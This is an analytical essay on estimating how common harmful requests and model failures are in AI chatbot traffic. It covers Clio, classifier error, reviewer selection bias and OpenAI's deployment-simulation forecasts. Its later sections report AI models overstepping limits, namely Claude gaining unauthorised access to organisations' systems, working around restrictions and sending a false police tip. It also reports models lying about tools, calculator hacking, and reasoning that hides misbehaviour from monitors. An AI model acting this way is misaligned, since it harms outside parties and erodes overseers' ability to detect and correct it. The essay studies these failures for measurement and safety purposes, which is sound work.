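The methods described so far assume that people can read a sample of private conversations. In 2024 Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't require this, and later studies of Claude have built on it. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system in which a language model first notes features of each conversation, such as its topic. A program then groups conversations with similar topics, and a model writes a title and summary for each group that leave out private details. Analysts see only the groups, after the system has removed any with too few accounts or conversations.

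The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% of them to the right category. That is accurate enough to estimate the share of conversations about web and mobile development, which made up more than 10% of the million real conversations they analysed. For a category that makes up 0.1% of conversations, the estimate would be unreliable because false assignments could easily outnumber the real cases.

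Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers often wrongly flagged help with job applications, programming questions about security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a group of conversations described as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

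These comparisons show where a classifier goes wrong but don't provide its sensitivity or specificity. The 31% would be a sensitivity only if every conversation in the group broke the rules. The researchers also treated the model's concern scores as correct, so any mistake the model and the classifiers share would go unnoticed.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It found a network of automated accounts this way, which used Claude to generate keywords for search engine optimisation, although none of their individual conversations broke the rules. But Clio detects patterns across many conversations, and its creators say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Their published results leave out business customers, whose rate of harmful requests may be quite different.

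Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR.

### Published rates

Besides OpenAI's figures on distress, two notable sources give rates for developers' own traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, estimates how often the model's replies break the company's rules. The table shows what each rate measures.

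| Source | Date | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 12–19 December 2025 | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | Conversation turns in which GPT-5.5's reply may break the harassment policy | 0.056% |

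None of these is the share of requests that are harmful.

#### Distress

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 measure distress, not malicious requests, though a few users may have asked for something the company's policies forbid, such as methods of suicide.

OpenAI says it must accept some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't give its system's precision or recall, or say whether it corrected the rates, so readers can't work out how far off the rates might be.

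The announcement reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. Their disagreement about roughly a quarter of the replies limits how precisely OpenAI can measure model failures. But the clinicians weren't judging whether users were in distress, so their agreement rate doesn't describe the accuracy of the 0.15% or the 0.07%.

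#### Distorted views of reality

Sharma and colleagues studied how often Claude might lead people to false beliefs or take over their decisions. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest. The filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the study provides no information on how common those were.

The study is still a good example of how to report a rare event. It found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. But the interval accounts only for sampling error. In a separate test, the filter kept just under 90% of the relevant conversations. If it also missed a tenth of these cases, the rate would be 0.053%, which is outside the interval.

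The researchers also compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings on a four-level severity scale, and more than 95% were within one level. A conversation that the model rated "severe" and a human rated "moderate" would count as agreement, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the conversations in the 0.076% were severe.

Rates also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems studied, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of usage. A chatbot that attracts fewer programmers could have a much higher overall rate even if its model behaved identically.

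#### Replies that break the rules

OpenAI obtained the 0.056% harassment figure by using the new model to replay recent conversations, as in its deployment simulation. The figure leaves out the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expects users to experience a lower rate. It also acknowledges that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

The rate covers only replies that break the policy, so it leaves out harmful requests that the model refuses. If GPT-5.5 refused nine out of ten requests for harassing text (an invented figure), such requests would be about ten times as common as the replies that break the policy. Without the true refusal rate, the share of harmful requests remains unknown.

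On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the model broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of cases, more than 300 times the rate OpenAI estimated for representative traffic.

OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding sessions to look for misaligned actions by the model, and found one at the second-highest level of severity in 0.01% of cases. Unusually, it published evidence about the sensitivity of its monitor, which detected such actions 97.6% of the time in 21 real transcripts but only 69% of the time in 63 borderline transcripts. When researchers removed the relevant type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor assigned the right severity to fewer than half of the serious cases. It may therefore be much less sensitive to kinds of failure that nobody has thought of yet.

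#### Counts of bans and reports

Transparency reports mostly contain counts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the following six months. Harmful requests may have become more common, but the increase could also come from more users, better detection or a few large networks of automated accounts.

The appeals data are just as hard to interpret. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. People banned by mistake are probably more likely to appeal than others, so 11% probably overstates the share of bans that were wrong. But some of them never appeal, so 0.4% probably understates it.

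Reports of child sexual abuse material have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for the first half of 2026, while Anthropic made 15,079. The difference doesn't show that such material is more common among OpenAI's users, since the companies differ in size and in what people upload. OpenAI also said in an earlier child safety report that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content.

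Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports on Pinterest and the prevalence of violations in their random samples. They keep the prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can't use Pinterest's figures as a benchmark for AI developers.

Ratios between two kinds of use also don't show how common each one is. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's statement that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. This would be true if 1% of conversations were for carrying out scams and 3% were for identifying them, or if the shares were 0.001% and 0.003%.

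The most detailed public accounts of misuse describe individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including Russian espionage and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and says they aren't typical of misuse.

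## What safety staff and outside evaluators get to see

A large developer's logs may hold hundreds of millions of conversations. An employee reads a tiny fraction of them, which is rarely a random sample. Anyone who guesses how common harmful requests are will draw on the conversations they have read, much as survey respondents draw on the people they meet and the news they remember. The size of the error depends on how those conversations reached them.

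### What each group reads

Enforcement reviewers mostly read material that software has selected. At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, act against the account or refer the case for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a small subset. Reviewers have only limited access to user data, so they presumably can't browse conversations to learn what ordinary users talk about.

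The software finds some kinds of harm far more easily than others. Hash matching, which can find only known files, produced 84% of the 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026. A classifier for new material produced 2,018, and only 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking and similar conduct. The reports would look much the same if grooming were common and hard to detect, so staff who handle them could easily conclude that most offenders upload known images, whether or not that is true.

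Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, read prompts that they or their colleagues wrote to make it fail. They learn how easily the model fails once someone tries, but not how many users try, because their prompts don't come from user traffic. Their work can also outnumber real misuse among the transcripts that monitoring systems flag. The Next Web describes a search of Anthropic's contractor platforms in which about 95% of the transcripts flagged as high risk came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attacks.

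Product staff usually work with totals, such as the share of conversations about each topic. This is the most representative of the four views, but it tends to omit rare categories. Anthropic's Clio, for example, normally removes groups with too few accounts or conversations before analysts see the results. Suppose a dashboard lists every topic above 0.5% of conversations, and fraud isn't on it. A product manager might assume almost nobody uses the model for fraud, when the share could be 0.4%.

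Outside evaluators rely on test sets and on public collections of conversations. To build one such collection, WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations collected and published. People with something to hide may have stayed away, or the free access may have attracted people who didn't want to use their own accounts. Nobody can tell from the collection which effect was larger. Some outsiders now get closer to private traffic, as in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, but the company chose which groups took part.

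### What no group sees in full

A developer sees only its own traffic. If someone sends one harmful request to each of four companies' chatbots, each company sees a user who did it only once. If a company bans someone, that person can move to a competitor, which probably won't know about the ban.

Developers also can't read everything that passes through their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered some business customers "zero data retention", which means the developer generally doesn't store their conversations after the model replies. A filter can still check a request as it arrives, but when staff discover a new kind of misuse, they can't search for it in conversations that weren't stored.

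Sometimes a developer doesn't realise that part of its traffic is unmonitored. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the filters were still off, didn't treat the platforms as a source of risk. In April an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had also obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic wrote that discovering the missing filters makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

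Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer gets no record of private use. If people switch to these models after a chatbot refuses to help them, harmful requests will become rarer in the chatbot's traffic even though overall misuse has not fallen.

Finally, some misuse looks harmless. A fraudster who wants a polite email about an overdue invoice sends the same request as an honest business. OpenAI notes that a single message may seem harmless even when it is part of a worrying pattern across several conversations. Reading more conversations helps only if reviewers can also connect them or learn what the user did next.

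### How selection changes the apparent rate

Selected exposure means seeing a sample in which some kinds of case are more likely to appear than in the whole population. Its effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of conversations that are harmful, h the chance that a harmful conversation reaches a reviewer, and k the chance that a harmless one does. Out of N conversations, the reviewer sees N × p × h harmful ones and N × (1 − p) × k harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds in the reviewer's queue:

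odds(queue) = odds(p) × h/k

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the software passes on half of the harmful conversations and one in a thousand of the harmless ones. The ratio h/k is then 0.5/0.001, or 500. Of a million conversations, 1,000 are harmful. The reviewer sees 500 of those and 999 harmless ones, so about a third of the queue is harmful, compared with 0.1% of all conversations.

When the queue contains everything a classifier flags, h is the classifier's sensitivity and k is one minus its specificity, so the harmful share of the queue is the classifier's precision.

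Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds(queue) = log-odds(p) + ln(h/k)

Selection with a ratio of 500 adds 6.2 to the log-odds at any true rate, whereas hedging adds more as the true rate falls. The table compares the harmful share of a queue selected at that ratio with the guess of someone who has an accurate impression of the traffic but hedges (with a weight of 0.5 and a typical value of 50%).

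| True rate | Harmful share of the queue | Guess of someone who hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

If the true rate falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the odds in the queue also fall to about a tenth, while the odds in the hedged guess fall only to about a third. On a graph of estimated against true log-odds, selection moves the whole line up and hedging flattens it. A reviewer who judges only from the queue could therefore be badly wrong about the level of misuse but right that it has doubled since last year.

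This works only while the ratio stays the same, and it often won't. Suppose harassment and fraud each make up 0.05% of conversations, and the software catches 80% of the harassment but 4% of the fraud. Reviewers will see 20 cases of harassment for every case of fraud. The ratio also changes whenever staff adjust a classifier threshold. If a lower threshold doubles the number of harmless conversations in the queue and adds almost no harmful ones, the harmful share of the queue drops from 33% to 20%, and reviewers may get the impression that users are behaving better.

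Each further round of selection multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful. If reviewers pass on 20% of the harmful conversations they read and 1% of the harmless ones, the odds rise by a factor of 20, and 91% of what the investigators receive is harmful. The investigators, who know the most about serious misuse, therefore work with the least representative sample.

Few of them can believe that most users are criminals, because they know that software and colleagues have selected the cases. But they would need to know the ratio to adjust for this correctly, and they could easily misjudge it by a factor of ten. A reviewer whose queue is a third harmful, and who assumes a ratio of 50 when it is really 500, will estimate the true rate at 1% instead of 0.1%.

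A reviewer could also estimate the rate of harmful conversations from the size of the queue. In the example, the queue holds 0.15% of all conversations and a third of it is harmful, so detected harmful conversations make up 0.05% of traffic. That is half the true rate, because the software misses half of the harmful conversations. In general this method gives p × h, which is too low unless the software catches every harmful conversation. If it catches only a tenth of them, the estimate is a tenth of the true rate. The same queue can therefore lead a reviewer to overestimate the rate by overlooking the harmless conversations that were never flagged, or to underestimate it by overlooking the harmful ones the software missed.

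In Brower and Landy's equation, h/k takes the place of the bias factor b, which multiplies the true odds before a person hedges. Laboratory results on salience are compatible with a b of about 2, but b could be in the hundreds for a reviewer who takes the queue at face value. Hedging would add little to this bias if the reviewer has read thousands of cases.

### What doctors believe about disease

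Doctors also see a selected sample of the population. In 1984 Patricia Cohen and Jacob Cohen described the "clinician's illusion", in which clinicians overestimate how long an illness usually lasts because long-term patients are overrepresented among the people they see. Their argument was statistical and didn't depend on clinicians having poor judgement. Suppose 90% of the people who develop an illness recover after a month, and 10% stay ill for ten years. Someone who is ill for ten years is 120 times as likely to be a patient on a given day as someone who is ill for a month. Long-term patients therefore make up 93% of the clinic's patients, although they are only 10% of the people who develop the illness.

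Review queues can also overrepresent accounts that send harmful requests repeatedly. An account that sends them every week for a year has 52 chances to appear in a queue, while someone who tries once out of curiosity has one. Reviewers may therefore think of misuse as the work of determined people, even if most people who send harmful requests do so only once.

The illusion predicts an error but doesn't show that clinicians make it. The best evidence on their actual estimates is a survey by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They gave written descriptions of patients to 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US primary care, and asked them to estimate, before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one, how likely each patient was to have a particular condition.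 An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published studies.

| Condition | Median estimate before the test | Evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

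The estimates were too high for every condition, and about 20 times too high for breast cancer before a mammogram. Fully qualified doctors gave a median estimate of 2% for breast cancer, compared with 5% for doctors in training, but 2% was still roughly eight times too high. They did slightly worse than doctors in training on pneumonia.

Hedging could account for some of this. With a weight of 0.5 and a typical value of 50%, the rescaling formula turns a true probability of 0.25% into an estimate of 4.8%, almost exactly the practitioners' answer for breast cancer. Hedging can't explain their answer for pneumonia, because hedging toward 50% never raises a probability of about a third to 80%. Selected exposure might explain it, if doctors remember the coughing, feverish patients who turned out to have pneumonia better than the ones who got well without a diagnosis. But Morgan and colleagues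 didn't measure what practitioners had seen, so this is a guess. Many practitioners may also have given a number that reflected how seriously they would take the case. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% would still have prescribed antibiotics.

The result for urinary tract infection may partly reflect how practitioners define infection. The patient had no pain or difficulty with urination, and experts don't count bacteria without symptoms as an infection. A practitioner who did count them would give a much higher answer without misjudging how common the bacteria are.

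In another survey question, practitioners estimated how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it. They were told that the disease affects one person in 1,000 and that the test has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%, since about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one. Selected exposure and uncertainty about the prevalence can't explain this error, because the question included the prevalence. Many respondents probably gave the specificity as their answer.

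A reviewer can use the same calculation to work out how many flagged conversations are harmful. An employee may know exactly how common harmful requests are and still believe that nearly everyone the classifier flags made one. Correcting estimates of prevalence would not fix that mistake, which is more consequential than misjudging prevalence.

### Searching for rare things

Unlike reviewers, employees who label a random sample see a representative set of conversations. But they may have to read a thousand to find a harmful one, and people are bad at spotting things that rare.

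In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears, a finding many others have since repeated. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They note that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share of targets people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. People become more reluctant to say that a target is there, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average in the combined data, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

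The average is probably somewhat too large. Caruso and colleagues found that the smaller studies reported the bigger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because those lacked the necessary data. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that people respond more quickly when targets are rare, and that they missed fewer targets when they could correct their last response. Some of the misses in the laboratory may therefore be slips by people who have got used to pressing "no", which someone labelling conversations can usually go back and correct.

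Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, which would be very common for a harmful request. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, covers much rarer targets, using data from millions of searches in a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

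If labellers did as badly with conversations, a true rate of 0.1% would come out as 0.027%. They probably do better, because a harmful request is often the subject of the whole conversation, not hidden among unrelated things like an object in a packed bag. The 27% figure is more worrying for harm that takes up one line of a long transcript, such as a single improper action by an AI agent during hours of programming.

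#### Categories that widen

In a separate line of research, Levari and colleagues found the opposite error in 2018. They showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. People were also more likely to judge neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous research proposals unethical when unethical ones became rare. If people who label conversations do the same, the figures could understate a real fall in harmful requests, because labellers would start to count milder requests as harmful.

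Whether people miss rare cases or see too many of them seems to depend largely on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, which appeared in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who learned after every display whether they were right missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 people who got no feedback didn't, but they more often reported a T that wasn't there. Feedback presumably teaches people that targets are rare, while people without it may suspect they are overlooking some.

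The widening effect isn't reliable outside simple sorting tasks, though. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people without feedback no longer missed rare cases more often, but didn't start to see too many either. In a study of skin lesions, the widening was weak.

Labellers at AI companies probably get little feedback, since nobody knows the right answer for most conversations. Enforcement teams get one-sided feedback. Users appeal against bans, so staff hear about some of the people they banned by mistake but not about those they should have caught. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. This feedback might make reviewers more cautious about banning, but the search experiments didn't test feedback that covers only false alarms.

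When harmful requests are rare, a classifier's false alarms can distort the measured rate more than many misses would. Even slightly widening the definition of a harmful request can have the same effect.

### What AI companies' staff expected

No well-known survey has asked AI company staff how common they think harmful requests are, the way YouGov asks Americans to estimate the size of population groups. The evidence on what staff believe comes mainly from the companies' own accounts of what surprised them.

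The most direct of these is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which covers roughly the first two years of outside developers' access to its language model GPT-3. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around the risks it expected from research, such as misleading political content and malware. It then stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. These included some it hadn't anticipated and others it had anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent". OpenAI's examples include spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

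OpenAI had also expected people to generate long misleading articles, so it limited the length of the model's output. In a later pilot study, such limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

Staff had thus underestimated some kinds of misuse, whereas the surveys suggest they would overestimate them. This fits the model by Bordalo and colleagues, in which people overestimate the rare things they are asked about and underestimate the ones that don't come to mind. Research and news coverage had made political disinformation easy to imagine, while few people were worrying about diet pills. But OpenAI gives no figures for what its staff expected or found, so staff may have underestimated spam while greatly overestimating misuse as a whole.

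Recent disclosures by Anthropic are about model failures rather than harmful requests, but they show how long staff can miss a rare event in their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In one, a Claude model performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The instructions had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or enter personal data but hadn't mentioned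 forms, so perhaps nobody was checking for this kind of failure.

Anthropic had already had to repeat a search for more serious incidents. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no further incidents of similar severity.

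Outsiders hadn't supplied the missing information. Two of the three organisations in the July report told Anthropic they hadn't noticed the intrusion, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their spam folder.

These searches also show that a count means little without a suitable denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. Anthropic deliberately made the larger search wide, and the model presumably had no chance to break into anything in most of those transcripts. An employee who remembers the four incidents could honestly quote either rate.

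These accounts are also a selected sample, because they all concern things that companies had overlooked. A company has good reason to explain itself when a model breaks into someone's systems, but much less reason to announce that a feared kind of misuse was rarer than its staff had thought. The accounts show that staff sometimes underestimate particular problems, but not that they usually do.

Staff with access to the same records don't necessarily agree with one another either. Before Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, it had a Claude model review a draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The Next Web quotes the model's finding that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. That disagreement was about the overall level of risk, but staff may disagree as much about how often particular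 things happen.

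## How forecasts made before release compared with later traffic

The deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compares estimates of very rare events with later measurements from real traffic, so it shows how accurate such estimates can be and whether their errors resemble those in the surveys. However, it forecasts model failures rather than harmful requests, and it tests statistical methods instead of people's guesses.

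### Replaying conversations with a new model

Researchers pick user messages at random from conversations with the current model and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader, another language model with written instructions for each category of failure, decides whether the reply fails in that way. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for that category. After release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users, and researchers compare the resulting failure rate with the forecast.

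The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. The main results are based on the April forecasts. The measured rates can't have influenced these forecasts, but the model was already in use when the team made them. The forecasts for the earlier models were entirely retrospective.

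### How close the forecasts came

The table shows 11 of the 20 categories, including the five rarest, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
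| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

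Across the three models with forecasts, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The most common failures are more than a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, so any method that gets the rough order right will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the measured rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates, and the median error was about 1.5-fold with either predictor.

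The researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The researchers scored each set of forecasts by how probable it made the observed counts, which gives common failures most of the weight. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple, but it lost slightly more than that on untrue facts. The researchers first entered GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less accurate than they were. Correcting this error eliminated the simulation's small lead.

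The simulation did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of them. The old rates are easier to improve on in these categories because, by definition, they are wrong by at least that factor. Still, large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and a forecast that reuses the old rates can never predict one.

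### Hard prompts as forecasts

Tests on deliberately hard prompts overrepresent bad cases. Williams and colleagues tested whether they can still show if a failure is becoming more or less common, looking at nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

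Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were always tied, and the researchers counted ties as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Because nobody knows before release which changes will be large, the results for all 27 cases matter too. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the hard prompts in 16.

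The hard prompts are a much worse guide to how common a failure is. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violence on 16.9% of the relevant prompts and disallowed sexual content on 6.7%, but in real traffic disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. The failure rate on hard prompts was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so dividing every score by the same number wouldn't produce realistic rates.

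The researchers therefore fitted a separate correction for each category:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose real rates they knew, and applied those values to GPT-5.4. This is the same kind of calibration as in the bathroom scale example, but three models are very few for fitting two numbers.

| Category | GPT-5.4's failures on hard prompts | Corrected estimate per 100,000 | Simulation's forecast | Measured |
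|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The correction worked well for violence and was closer than the simulation for harassment, but it failed badly for non-violent wrongdoing. Earlier models had failed on 8% to 16% of the old hard prompts in that category, and GPT-5.4 failed on none, so the formula had to extrapolate far beyond the data it was based on. It predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate had barely fallen, from 13.3 to 11.4.

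Overall, the simulation's estimates were more accurate than the corrected ones in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they fixed an error in the correction after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users start sending different messages, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations with users. This kept the users' messages and the model the same as in real traffic, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation.

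Most of the gap in the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since changed that software. Simulating tools is a more lasting problem. Calculator hacking, for example, depends on how a model uses its browser, and a simulation can't easily recreate the web as it was when the user asked.

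Changes in users' messages mattered less, but these releases were only months apart and the product stayed broadly similar. The researchers warn that the result might not hold if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, because people may use it for different purposes.

Failure rates also vary while the same model is in use, and for the typical category they varied more between weeks of one deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may reflect OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model. GPT-5.4's measured rates come from a single two-week period that began a week after release, so even a forecast that matched them exactly could have been wrong a month later. Similarly, an employee who correctly remembers a rate from the spring may be wrong about the rate in the autumn.

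### Errors in both the forecast and the measurement

The study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models, the coding product Codex, OpenAI employees' conversations, and conversations with attached files. Someone with a harmful purpose might well prefer a Temporary Chat. Since the forecast and the measured rate both leave out these conversations, they can match exactly and still be far from the rate in all traffic.

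Grader errors can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 replies are failures, and the grader catches half of them both before and after release. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 10 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

Both rates also include the grader's false alarms, some of which OpenAI has found in its own tests. On hard prompts about hate, GPT-5.5's failure rate appeared to be 13.2%, more than double GPT-5.4's 5.7%. OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also says the grader for untrue facts has lower precision, and that category strongly influenced the comparison with GPT-5.2's old rates.

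For several categories, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to state fewer untrue facts, both in the simulation and in real use. This may become a practical problem, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

The grader also counts only failures that someone has already described. To look for others, Williams and colleagues automatically searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, but this assumes that the search detects any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. Their only evidence for this is that the search found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1,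 and calculator hacking was unusually common in that model.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which outside evaluators can replay even though they can't replay private ones. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When they compared two models on the same failure, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would do better in real use 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

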